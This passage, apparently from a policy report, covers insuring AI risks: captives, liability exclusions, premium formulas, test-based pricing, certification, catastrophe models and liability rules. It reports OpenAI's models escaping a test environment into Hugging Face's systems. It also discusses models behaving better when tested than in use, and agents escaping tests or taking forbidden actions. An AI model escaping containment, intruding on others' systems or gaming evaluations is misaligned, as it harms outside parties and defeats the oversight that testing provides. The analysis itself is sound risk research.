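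OpenAI and Anthropic have looked for other ways to prepare for large claims. Both were considering paying claims with money raised from investors, of which OpenAI had about $60 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Both have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and funds to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks.

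Suppose a developer puts $600 million into a captive, which then buys reinsurance for the next $400 million of any loss. If the developer loses $1 billion, the reinsurers pay $400 million and the developer bears the other $600 million. The developer still benefits from the captive, because it set the money aside before the loss, when it might have spent it on computing, and gained access to reinsurers, which usually deal only with insurance companies. A captive may also bring tax advantages.

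CSIS describes a captive as a partition of the company's balance sheet, because it adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance. It also adds no outside supervision, and a developer that insures itself has the same reason to avoid losses as it had before it set up the captive. Reinsurers, if there are any, are the only new party that might demand safer conduct.

Developers also limit their liability through their contracts with customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception to their usual caps for intellectual property, and promise to defend business customers who are sued for infringement, the risk that customers' lawyers asked about first. A firm that publishes an AI-written brochure containing someone else's copyrighted text can therefore turn to the developer. The promise does not cover discrimination, defamation, injury, fraud or an agent's unauthorized actions,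 which remain subject to the cap of twelve months' fees. The employers in the hiring case would therefore not benefit from it.

A cap in a contract binds only the parties who signed it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The two companies had no contract, so they had agreed on neither a cap on Hugging Face's claims nor a remedy. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million in computing power to build defences for the wider community. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. A developer has most reason to insure against claims like this, from parties it has no contract with, because it cannot limit them in advance.

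### From silent cover to exclusions

Silent cover protects customers at no extra charge, but it leaves insurers with a liability they have not priced. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that insurers selling commercial general liability policies do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Most businesses hold these policies, which cover injuries to other people, damage to other people's property, and certain harms such as defamation in advertising. Lawsuits are also increasing, with Wolfe Research estimating that consumers brought about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025, more than double the number in 2024. Testudo's data show that the cumulative total of American suits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though a cumulative total can only rise, and this one started from a very low base.

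Insurers can cap AI losses at a small part of a policy's total limit, called a sublimit. A $10 million cyber policy, for example, might cover only $500,000 of AI losses. Insurers can also exclude AI altogether with an endorsement, a page that changes the terms of a standard policy. Most American insurers take such wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for both bodily injury and advertising injury, while CG 40 48 removes it only for advertising and personal injury, a category that includes defamation.

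The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed its own, much broader wording, which excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. Under this wording, a defendant can lose coverage for a claim just because the complaint alleges that AI was used. The table shows how the exclusions might affect three claims that a general liability policy would otherwise pay.

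| Claim against a business | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong instructions lead to a customer's injury | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |
| An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Bad wiring in a heater with an AI thermostat burns a customer | Probably covered | Covered | Excluded |

It is unclear whether CG 40 47 would exclude the heater claim because, according to aicentral, the ISO forms define generative AI broadly enough to include some automated decision-making tools. A court would also have to decide how closely the AI must be connected to the harm. Bloomberg Law advises customers to look for exclusions of claims "for" an AI-related harm, which are narrower than exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. A narrow exclusion should leave the burn covered, because the thermostat had nothing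 to do with the bad wiring.

Older exclusions can also rule out cover for AI losses without mentioning AI. General liability policies often exclude losses related to data or professional services, and an insurer may argue that an AI error falls under one of these exclusions. If a cyber policy covers the acts of a "user" and defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover the acts of a rogue AI agent. According to Bloomberg Law, customers should currently worry more about these traditional exclusions than about the new ones.

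Published counts of exclusions are a poor guide to how much cover remains. The Geneva Association, adapting work by Aon, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate insurance and marked each combination as available, limited or excluded. CSIS counts 90 exclusions among the 112 combinations and calls the result a map of what insurers do not cover. But companies buy several policies because each covers different things. If each of the 14 risks were covered by exactly one of the eight policies, the table would show 98 exclusions, yet a company that held all eight would have no gap. It is more worrying that some of the risks are excluded under every kind of policy.

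Employment practices policies still cover discrimination by hiring software. The employers in the hiring case could probably claim on these policies, and the new ISO forms would not stop them, because the forms apply to general liability policies.

### Filing an exclusion and applying it

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state records cited by Bloomberg Law. That is about 48 per state. Insurers usually have to file the same wording separately in each state where they want to use it, so the total probably represents dozens of insurers rather than thousands. CSIS similarly counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests.

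Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but a customer loses cover only when the insurer adds the exclusion to the customer's policy, usually at the annual renewal. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed, and its spokesman told the Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Some of the 2,369 filings may therefore reflect routine more than a decision about AI.

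Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of the exclusions as limited so far. This is some evidence of what insurers intend, since most policies last a year and nearly all came up for renewal during 2026. But many renewals would have taken place before the insurer had approval to use the exclusions, so 2027 will be a better test. CSIS thinks exclusions could become the norm in the next round of renewals. ISO is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

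Customers have some power to resist AI exclusions. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted. The threat is credible as long as some insurers still offer cover without the exclusion. A large client with a good broker can probably find one, but a small business that buys a standard policy may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

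The filings also give an incomplete picture of the market. RAND examined filings from admitted insurers, which are licensed by the states where they sell, and sorted their responses to AI into exclusions, endorsements, affirmative cover and silence. Unusual risks often go to insurers outside the admitted market, which generally don't have to file their policy wording. RAND also found that most reported AI incidents involve misinformation, while lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. An insurer that studied only court cases would therefore learn much less about the errors its customers are most likely to make than about copyright.

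### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Abraham and Sharkey called worries about insurability exaggerated in May 2026, and the market for ordinary losses has so far behaved much as they expected. Insurers have gained the right to exclude AI but have made limited use of that right, and several have begun to sell affirmative cover to businesses of all sizes. Insurers were paying for the kinds of loss that AI can cause, such as an injury from a chatbot's bad advice or a defamatory advertisement, long before AI.

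The silent cover they point to supports their argument less than it seems to. An insurer that covers AI only because it wrote its policy before anyone thought of the problem has not shown that it can price the risk. It may withdraw the cover after a few expensive claims, and many insurers now have an approved form for doing so. The affirmative policies are better evidence because their sellers chose to take on the risk, but most are too new to have a long claims record.

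The insurance market provides almost no support for their argument when losses are catastrophic. Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb $500 million in losses from one company. Even if a developer could buy that much cover, it would have to pay the other $9.5 billion of a $10 billion accident itself.

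## How a premium could be set without a history of losses

Most insurance prices start from past claims. A car insurer knows how often young drivers crash and what the repairs cost, so it can work out the average loss and add a margin. Nobody has such a record for billion-dollar AI accidents, and there won't be one until several have happened. An insurer that wants to sell a developer much more cover than the $50 million policies now on offer has to estimate the risk some other way. It could test the AI system, model imagined catastrophes or poll experts.

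### What goes into a premium

A premium has to pay for the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of its capital, which is the money it keeps in reserve for claims larger than the average:

premium = *E* + *X* + *c* · *K*

*E* is the expected loss, *X* the expenses and *K* the capital behind the policy. Investors who supply that capital could lose it, so they want a yearly return of *c* on top of the interest it earns.

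A policy with a $1 billion limit and a 1% chance each year of a total loss has an expected annual loss of $10 million. An insurer with no other business must hold nearly the whole limit in reserve to be sure of paying, and if investors want an 8% annual return on that money, the premium rises by about $80 million. Inspections, commissions and staff add another $5 million. The premium comes to $95 million, which is 9.5% of the limit and 9.5 times the expected loss.

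Real quotes might look similar. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a few of them might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic losses up to a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that they would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. The cost of capital could account for most of a price of 8%, so that price wouldn't necessarily mean that insurers expect a disaster every dozen years.

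An insurer of many independent risks charges far less because it needs little capital. If it sells 10,000 policies with limits of $100,000 each, it could owe at most the same $1 billion in total. With a 1% chance of loss on each policy, it expects 100 claims a year, give or take about ten. Enough money to pay 150 claims would cover all but extremely rare years.

| | One policy | 10,000 independent policies |
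|---|---|---|
| Total limits | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Capital beyond the expected loss | Nearly $1 billion | $5 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | About $80 million | $0.4 million |

Trout and colleagues likewise point out that an insurer covering AI agents needs much more capital when losses vary more, even if the expected loss stays the same.

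A large reinsurer can lower the price of the single policy by using the same capital to back unrelated risks. Suppose it covers 20 independent risks of this kind and holds $3 billion for all of them. That pays for three total losses in one year, and the chance of a fourth is only about 1 in 23,000. Each policy now needs $150 million of capital, which costs $12 million a year, and the premium falls from $95 million to $27 million. This works only if the 20 risks are independent. The reinsurer could perhaps include one AI developer but not ten, because a single court ruling that widened developers' liability would raise the losses on all ten policies.

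The formula also shows which information is worth most. If a developer with a stand-alone policy convinces its insurer that the chance of disaster is half as large, the premium falls by $5 million. If it convinces the insurer that the loss could never exceed $500 million, the premium falls by $45 million, because the expected loss falls by $5 million and the cost of capital by $40 million. Evidence about the worst case therefore saves nine times as much, but it is also much harder to get.

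### Testing in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing AI agents that relies mainly on tests:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, and the next three adjust it. For example, a bank might use an AI agent that has 8 million customer conversations a year (the exposure). In tests, it gives harmful advice once in 200,000 conversations (the probability). Similar mistakes by the bank's staff have cost $5,000 on average (the severity). The insurer expects 40 incidents a year, costing $200,000 in total. It multiplies this total by 0.8 because the agent has good safeguards, by 1.5 because errors in finance are expensive, and by 1.25 because the same fault might hit other customers too. That makes $300,000, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to about $333,000.

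An insurer can estimate the probability of a failure from performance evaluations, which simulate the agent's ordinary work and count its failures. It can estimate severity from the cost of comparable human errors and from red-teaming results, such as whether specialists can trick the system into leaking customers' records. It can measure exposure by how often the customer uses the model, which is more precise than the usual proxy, company revenue. If premiums reflected usage, a firm that uses its agent twice a week would no longer subsidize a firm that runs its agent all day.

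Even where claims records exist, tests have an advantage over them because they measure the system the insurer is about to cover. An industry average hides large differences between systems. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied greatly, apparently because some developers had installed much better safeguards. Insurers already adjust premiums for differences like this. Nuclear insurers' premiums vary by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers take up to 25% off for customers with excellent security.

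Frequent, minor failures are easy to measure. If a system completes *n* tests without a failure, an insurer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the bank's agent fails less than once in 200,000 conversations, a tester needs about 600,000 simulated conversations without a failure, which is feasible because software can run them. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in a billion conversations would take about 3 billion simulations, and they would have to include whatever unusual circumstances trigger it.

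Red-teaming has a similar limit. Trout and colleagues recommend it for finding the upper bound of the damage a system can do. But a successful attack proves only that the damage can be at least that large, and an attack may fail just because the attackers ran out of time. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, alongside other models at different budgets. At the lower budgets, other models did about as well as Mythos, according to an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society. An insurer that relied on a low-budget test would have put them in the same class as Mythos. Even after the higher-budget tests, AISI could not say whether Mythos would be able to break into well-defended systems.

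The pricing formula may count safeguards twice if testers run the agent with them switched on, because the measured failure rate already reflects them and the insurer then also gives a discount for them. The formula also has no separate terms for expenses or the cost of capital, so the accumulation term and the profit margin must cover both. This hardly matters for the bank. In the $1 billion case, however, the insurer must charge at least $90 million for an expected loss of $10 million, so with a 10% profit margin the accumulation term would have to be about 8. Most of the premium for catastrophic losses would therefore depend on accumulation, which Trout and colleagues call the most uncertain part of pricing and the one where traditional methods help least.

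### Certification and AIUC-1

An insurer that tests every customer from scratch has to charge for the work. It can save money by accepting a certificate from an auditor who has already checked the system against a published standard. AIUC wrote its standard, AIUC-1, for this purpose. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other standards, using the treatment of hallucinations (answers an AI invents) to show how detailed each one is.

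| Standard and issuer | Tests of reliability | Rules on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization | Required, with no pass mark | None |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Recommended, with no pass mark | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Required, with no pass mark | Only a general check on the system's output |
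| AIUC-1, from AIUC | Required every quarter, with pass marks | Prescribes safeguards and tests by an outside evaluator |

A pass mark gives an underwriter a number to work with. Asking whether a car can stop within a certain distance is more useful than asking whether it has brakes. AIUC also revises its standard every quarter, whereas ISO and the American institute take years to revise theirs. But all this detail makes AIUC-1 more of a burden on companies than the other standards, and companies have to keep up with its changes.

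The comparison deserves some caution because three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose this, note the standard's drawbacks and say they relied only on the text of each standard. Their co-authors checked the section for accuracy but took no position on whether AIUC-1 is better. Stronger evidence would be a record of certified companies making fewer claims than similar uncertified companies, but AIUC-1 dates only from 2025.

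The standard also covers only the product that a business builds on a model, with no controls for the company that supplies the model or the cloud service that runs it. In the hiring case, an auditor could have confirmed that the screening software tested its rankings for bias, kept logs and let a person overrule it. But the fault came from an update to the underlying model, which an AIUC-1 audit would not have examined before its release. If the update arrived a week after the quarterly tests, the software could have marked down older applicants for most of three months while its certificate was still valid.

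### Why test results can mislead an insurer

AI changes so fast that records of its performance soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, while the lessons from claims can take a year or more to reach underwriters. At that rate, task length grows about eightfold in a year, so an insurer that relied on last year's claims would be basing its premiums on agents that did much shorter tasks. Tests give results sooner, but even those can go out of date before an annual policy ends. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers charge by usage during the year and make payouts conditional on the customer keeping up with the current standard.

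A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action once in a million tasks when tested but once in 10,000 in use. An insurer that trusted the test would charge a hundredth of the right amount for that risk, and repeating the test would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure.

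The insurer can check the tests against records of real use. Trout and colleagues want model providers to share data such as how often an agent moves money or changes outside systems, and how often the provider's own filters block a request. If the filters block agents far more often in real use than in tests, the tests understate how often agents misbehave. This comparison would catch frequent misbehaviour, but not a model that behaved well until a rare opportunity arose.

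Sometimes the insurer cannot test the model at all. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a vetted group of partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Ed Pocock of the broker Gallagher Re calls this restricted distribution, a new category alongside open-source, open-weight and proprietary models. According to Global Reinsurance, he said in June 2026, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". He thinks insurers might add a charge for uncertainty instead. Risk &amp; Insurance reports that Gallagher Re also considers current evaluation methods unreliable, so access alone would not solve the pricing problem.

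A charge for uncertainty would fall on careful and careless developers alike, which would bring back adverse selection. But Pocock's conclusion seems too strong when applied to the developer's own insurer. AISI tested Mythos, which shows that a developer can let outsiders examine a restricted model without releasing it. A developer that wants $1 billion of cover could give its insurer's specialists the same access under a confidentiality agreement, and the insurer could refuse to quote a premium without that access. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers offer meaningfully lower premiums to developers that give them deeper access.

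Insurers of companies other than the AI developer have a harder time learning what a model can do. A hospital's cyber insurer needs to know what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the hospital's network, but neither the insurer nor the hospital has a contract with Anthropic that would let them find out. The insurer therefore depends on what AISI chooses to test and publish.

### Modelling a catastrophe that has not happened

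Property insurers also have little data on rare hurricanes, so they build catastrophe models, which combine a list of possible storms with the location and strength of the buildings they insure. An AI version would list possible failures, estimate how often each might happen, and trace which customers would suffer losses. In this invented example, an insurer considers only three failures.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Insured loss | Expected loss per year |
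|---|---|---|---|
| A model provider goes offline for days | 1 in 20 | $40 million | $2 million |
| A faulty update reaches thousands of users | 1 in 100 | $300 million | $3 million |
| Automated attacks exploit a flaw in common software | 1 in 500 | $1 billion | $2 million |

The expected loss is $7 million. Insurers often decide how much capital to hold by looking at the 1-in-250-year loss, the amount that annual losses have at most a 0.4% chance of exceeding. Here that amount is $300 million. Only the attacks, or an outage and a faulty update in the same year, would cost more, and the chance of either is about 0.25%. Holding $300 million of capital costs $24 million a year at 8%.

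If another modeller puts the chance of the attacks at 1 in 200, the expected loss rises by just $3 million, but the 1-in-250-year loss jumps to $1 billion and the cost of capital to $80 million. Nobody could tell from experience which modeller was right, because 50 years without attacks would have a 90% chance under the first modeller's estimate and a 78% chance under the second's.

Insurers still have to build most of this for AI. Trout and colleagues call on modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's, and on academic groups, to produce scenarios with loss estimates, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks. Loss models need data on which businesses depend on which AI models, but this data is scarce, and CSIS found that insurers cannot see which AI models their own customers run. Loss models also need an understanding of how AI agents fail in groups,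 which Trout and colleagues guess no more than fifty people in the world study full-time.

Trout reviewed how insurers have done with other catastrophes. Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious reactor accident in every 400 years of operation. A well-known government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. In 1992, a study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

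That suggests that careful inspection can substitute for a record of accidents, but it is hard to infer an insurer's beliefs from its premiums, because the cost of capital can account for most of the price. The estimates implied by the nuclear insurers' premiums may have been more accurate partly because the insurers had charged extra for a risk they did not understand. Overcharging for a dangerous technology keeps an insurer solvent, but it makes the price a poor guide to how much safety is worth buying.

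Cyber insurers also came through their largest tests so far. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet across the American market they paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims, below their usual target of 40% to 60%. But they had capped or excluded many catastrophic losses, and $3 billion is small compared with the disasters in their scenarios. Published estimates of a catastrophic cyber loss range from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of the gap comes from what the studies count, since the lower figure covers only insured losses and the higher one includes five years of damage to the American economy. Trout thinks the estimates might agree to within a factor of ten if they all counted the same thing, though that is still a wide range for an insurer deciding how much capital to hold.

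Insurers have done worst with events they had not anticipated. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics for years, but property insurers lost heavily on business interruption policies because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they have recognized it. The AI scenarios that people already discuss, such as a faulty update or an attack on the power grid, are therefore good candidates for modelling, but insurers will probably charge nothing for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

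### Paying experts to answer honestly

Someone has to supply the probabilities in a catastrophe model, and the people who know most about frontier AI tend to work for the companies that build it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests a government indemnity programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, with a higher fee for a higher risk. The government would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster. Industry and independent experts would estimate how likely it was, given the amount of computing used to train the model.

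Forecasters usually earn their reward once it is clear whether the event happened. This doesn't work for a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years, or one that would leave nobody alive to collect the reward. Trout turns to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It scores experts by comparing their answers with one another, so it works even when nobody knows the correct answer.

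Each expert chooses an answer from a list and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An expert who chooses answer *a* receives:

score = ln(*f*ₐ / *g*ₐ) + *w* · Σⱼ *f*ⱼ · ln(*p*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ)

Here *f*ⱼ is the share of experts who chose answer *j*, and *p*ⱼ is this expert's prediction of that share. The organizers get *g*ⱼ by taking the geometric mean of everybody's predictions, which means multiplying the *n* predictions together and taking the *n*th root. The first part of the score is positive if the expert's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero if her predictions were perfect and negative otherwise, and the positive number *w* sets how much this part counts.

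The reason for rewarding a surprisingly common answer is that a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose experts are asked whether a certain disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. They all start out thinking it equally likely that 40% of experts privately believe "yes" or that 10% do. By Bayes' rule, an expert who believes "yes" then gives the 40% case a probability of 80%, and expects 34% of experts to say "yes". An expert who believes "no" gives the 40% case a probability of 40%, and expects 22% to say "yes".

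If the true share is 40% and everyone answers honestly, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 26.2%. Each "yes" answer then scores ln(0.40/0.262), or 0.42. The same calculation gives the other scores for the first part of the formula.

| Answer | Score if 40% believe "yes" | Score if 10% believe "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| "No" | −0.20 | 0.16 |

The expert who believes "yes" gives these columns weights of 80% and 20%, so she expects to score 0.17 if she answers honestly and −0.12 if she lies. The expert who believes "no" gives them weights of 40% and 60%, and expects 0.02 for the truth and −0.33 for a lie. Both expect a higher score from being honest, and neither has to know whether the disaster will happen. The second part of the score gives them a reason to report their predictions honestly too.

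The result depends on several assumptions. There must be enough experts that no single answer noticeably shifts the averages. They must start from similar beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Each must expect most of the others to be honest, because an expert who thinks everyone else will lie may do better by lying too. They must not already know how the others will answer, so Trout would bar participants from running their own polls just before the official one and fine them heavily for colluding. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, though the studies so far fit the theory.

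Even if all of this holds, the rule rewards honesty, not accuracy. If the experts have all read the same mistaken paper, they can honestly give the same wrong answer and still be paid. A larger payment might persuade some of them to investigate further, but only if they expect the others to do the same.

### When the experts work for the companies

A developer that answers the survey also pays the fee, which can matter far more to it than its score. Suppose the government averages the answers of 20 experts about a disaster that would cost $50 billion, and charges the developer a yearly fee equal to the expected damage. If the developer's expert says 0.1% when she believes 1%, the average drops by 0.045 percentage points and the fee by $22.5 million. To outweigh that saving, the payment for one expert's honesty would have to run into the tens of millions of dollars.

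Trout offers several remedies. The government could increase the payments until they outweighed the saving. It could ensure that most of the experts had no ties to the industry, which would also help convince everyone that the others were being honest. Or it could ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could then lower their fees only by agreeing to understate one another's risks, and each would be tempted to break the agreement because reporting higher risks would raise its rivals' fees.

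However, a developer whose answers affect only its competitors' fees gains by exaggerating their risks, just as it gained before by playing down its own. If the government responds by giving developers' answers little weight, it loses much of the private knowledge the survey was meant to collect. Independent experts may also be hard to find in a small field where people move between companies, hold shares in them or depend on them for research funding.

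Honest and independent experts can still disagree widely about rare events. The two estimates for nuclear accidents differed by a factor of 50, even though engineers could inspect the machine's parts. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The average is 2.2%, nearly all of it from the highest estimate, while the median is 0.1%. On a $1 billion policy, the expected loss would be $22 million using the average and $1 million using the median. An insurer cannot use the truth serum to choose between them, because all five experts may have answered honestly.

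## Liability law and compulsory insurance for AI developers

How far insurance can replace regulation depends on liability law. A developer has little reason to buy liability insurance if it expects to owe other people nothing or could never pay what it owed. An insurer also has no reason to demand precautions against harm for which no court would hold its customer liable.

### What a developer stands to lose

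Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $250 million a year to society but only $25 million to the developer, so the developer will skip it if it costs $100 million a year. The developer also gains nothing from a precaution that reduces the harm to $100 billion, since it would go bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in the magazine Noema that a company has no financial reason to avoid further harm once the damage is enough to bankrupt it.

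This is the judgment-proof problem, and compulsory insurance is the standard remedy. If the developer must also carry a $20 billion policy, the premium has to cover another $20 million of expected losses each year. Halving the chance of disaster would then save the developer $35 million, provided that the insurer notices the precaution and cuts the premium, but this is still only a seventh of what the precaution is worth. The same policy has a far larger effect on a developer worth $1 billion, because it raises the amount at stake from $1 billion to $21 billion.

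According to Trout, studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling, provide strong evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy protects them, and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces this problem.

In 2025 Trout asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from nervous investors. Anthropic has since accumulated about $131 billion, so it too could now easily survive such a judgment.

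Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that being judgment-proof is not the main reason these companies take too little care. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for customers, on safety research that benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it, and on overconfident founders. A premium can counteract overconfidence even at a rich company, because the company has to pay it this year even if the founder believes that no lawsuit will ever come.

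His test stops at $20 billion, however. A judgment of $500 billion would ruin most developers, and no insurer could make up the difference.

### How the liability rules compare

If a developer worth $50 billion has a $20 billion insurance policy and its model does $100 billion of harm to third parties, who pays depends on the law.

| Rule | Developer and its insurer pay | Other AI companies pay | Victims bear |
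|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the developer took reasonable care | nothing | nothing | $100 billion |
| Negligence, and it did not | $70 billion | nothing | $30 billion |
| Strict liability | $70 billion | nothing | $30 billion |
| Strict liability with a $20 billion cap | $20 billion | nothing | $80 billion |
| Strict liability, with the industry sharing the rest | $70 billion | $30 billion | nothing |

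Under negligence, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts tend to judge this by comparing the developer with the rest of its industry, although in theory a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer may therefore owe nothing if its rivals are equally careless. Its insurer can then save money by helping it argue that it met the standard, instead of by preventing accidents. Trout adds that an insurer covering the whole industry might prefer the standard to stay low.

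Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. The rule makes developers account for the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. If a product earns $3 million a year but still causes $5 million of expected harm, a careful developer would sell it under negligence but withdraw it under strict liability.

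In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability partly because developers do not collect all the benefits of their work. If a product saves the public $10 million a year that the developer cannot charge for, strict liability could drive it off the market even though it is worthwhile. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but extend it in two ways. Victims could recover economic and emotional losses when a model acts much as a serious human wrongdoer would. And if a model does something closely resembling a crime, a jury could hear the case without further proof that the developer was careless.

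Insurers pay more claims under strict liability, but they spend less on disputes over fault and can predict outcomes more easily. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, see uncertainty about who is liable as itself a serious threat to insurability. On that view, liability under a harsh but clear rule may be easier to insure than liability under a lenient rule that courts have yet to clarify.

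Channelling removes some of that doubt by making one party answer for every claim from an accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) borrows the idea from nuclear power and proposes making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Insurers could then put all their capital behind one policy, whereas without channelling the developer, its cloud provider and its customers may each buy cover for the same accident, which ties up capital three times. But the other parties would have less reason to take care. If the rule applied to the hiring case, the employers would owe nothing and might stop checking the rankings.

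With a cap on liability, the insurer knows the most it can lose, which lowers the cost of capital. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubts that going much beyond $200 billion would make anyone more careful. These two conditions are hard to meet together, because Alphabet and Microsoft are worth trillions and a $200 billion cap would excuse them from damages they could afford. That cap is also ten times what Trout thinks insurers could supply. Faure and Li see no need for a cap, because the law can leave liability unlimited and limit only the amount that a developer has to insure.

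Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), by contrast, proposes that other frontier developers pay what the responsible one cannot. This is the only rule in the table that compensates every victim. It doesn't increase the responsible developer's losses, so any extra care has to come from rivals, who now have a reason to monitor that developer. The rule would be awkward for insurers, because an insurer could inspect its own customer thoroughly and still have to pay for harm caused by another company.

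### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay for them. Because courts could not collect damages after such a disaster, Weil proposes that they award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an earlier, smaller accident reveals the same danger.

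Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 in 100 chance each year of escaping from a test and doing $100 million of damage. The same weakness brings a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which adds $10 million a year of expected harm. If *p* is the yearly chance of the near miss, *q* the chance of the disaster and *D* its cost, the developer bears the full risk when

punitive damages = *q* · *D* / *p*

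That adds $1 billion to the $100 million for each escape. The developer now expects to pay $11 million a year, which equals the total expected harm, and it can afford the award.

The award depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster, which is the hardest figure in the formula to know. If it is 1 in 1,000, the award rises to $100 billion, and a developer worth $50 billion is judgment-proof again. Weil would therefore combine punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). Some American states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change that rule too. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's post on the forum LessWrong, identifies further obstacles in current law, which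 requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages.

A developer might also prevent the near misses without making the disaster less likely, for example by blocking the one escape route its agents have used so far. Weil accepts this objection and would give most weight to accidents whose prevention also reduces the larger risk. He concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare.

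### A victim with no contract

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI to settle who should pay. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's commentary *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged the intrusion and attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally. Seven months before the intrusion, Trout had given a nearly identical example of an accident that harms outsiders, in which a model still in testing escapes and commits computer crimes.

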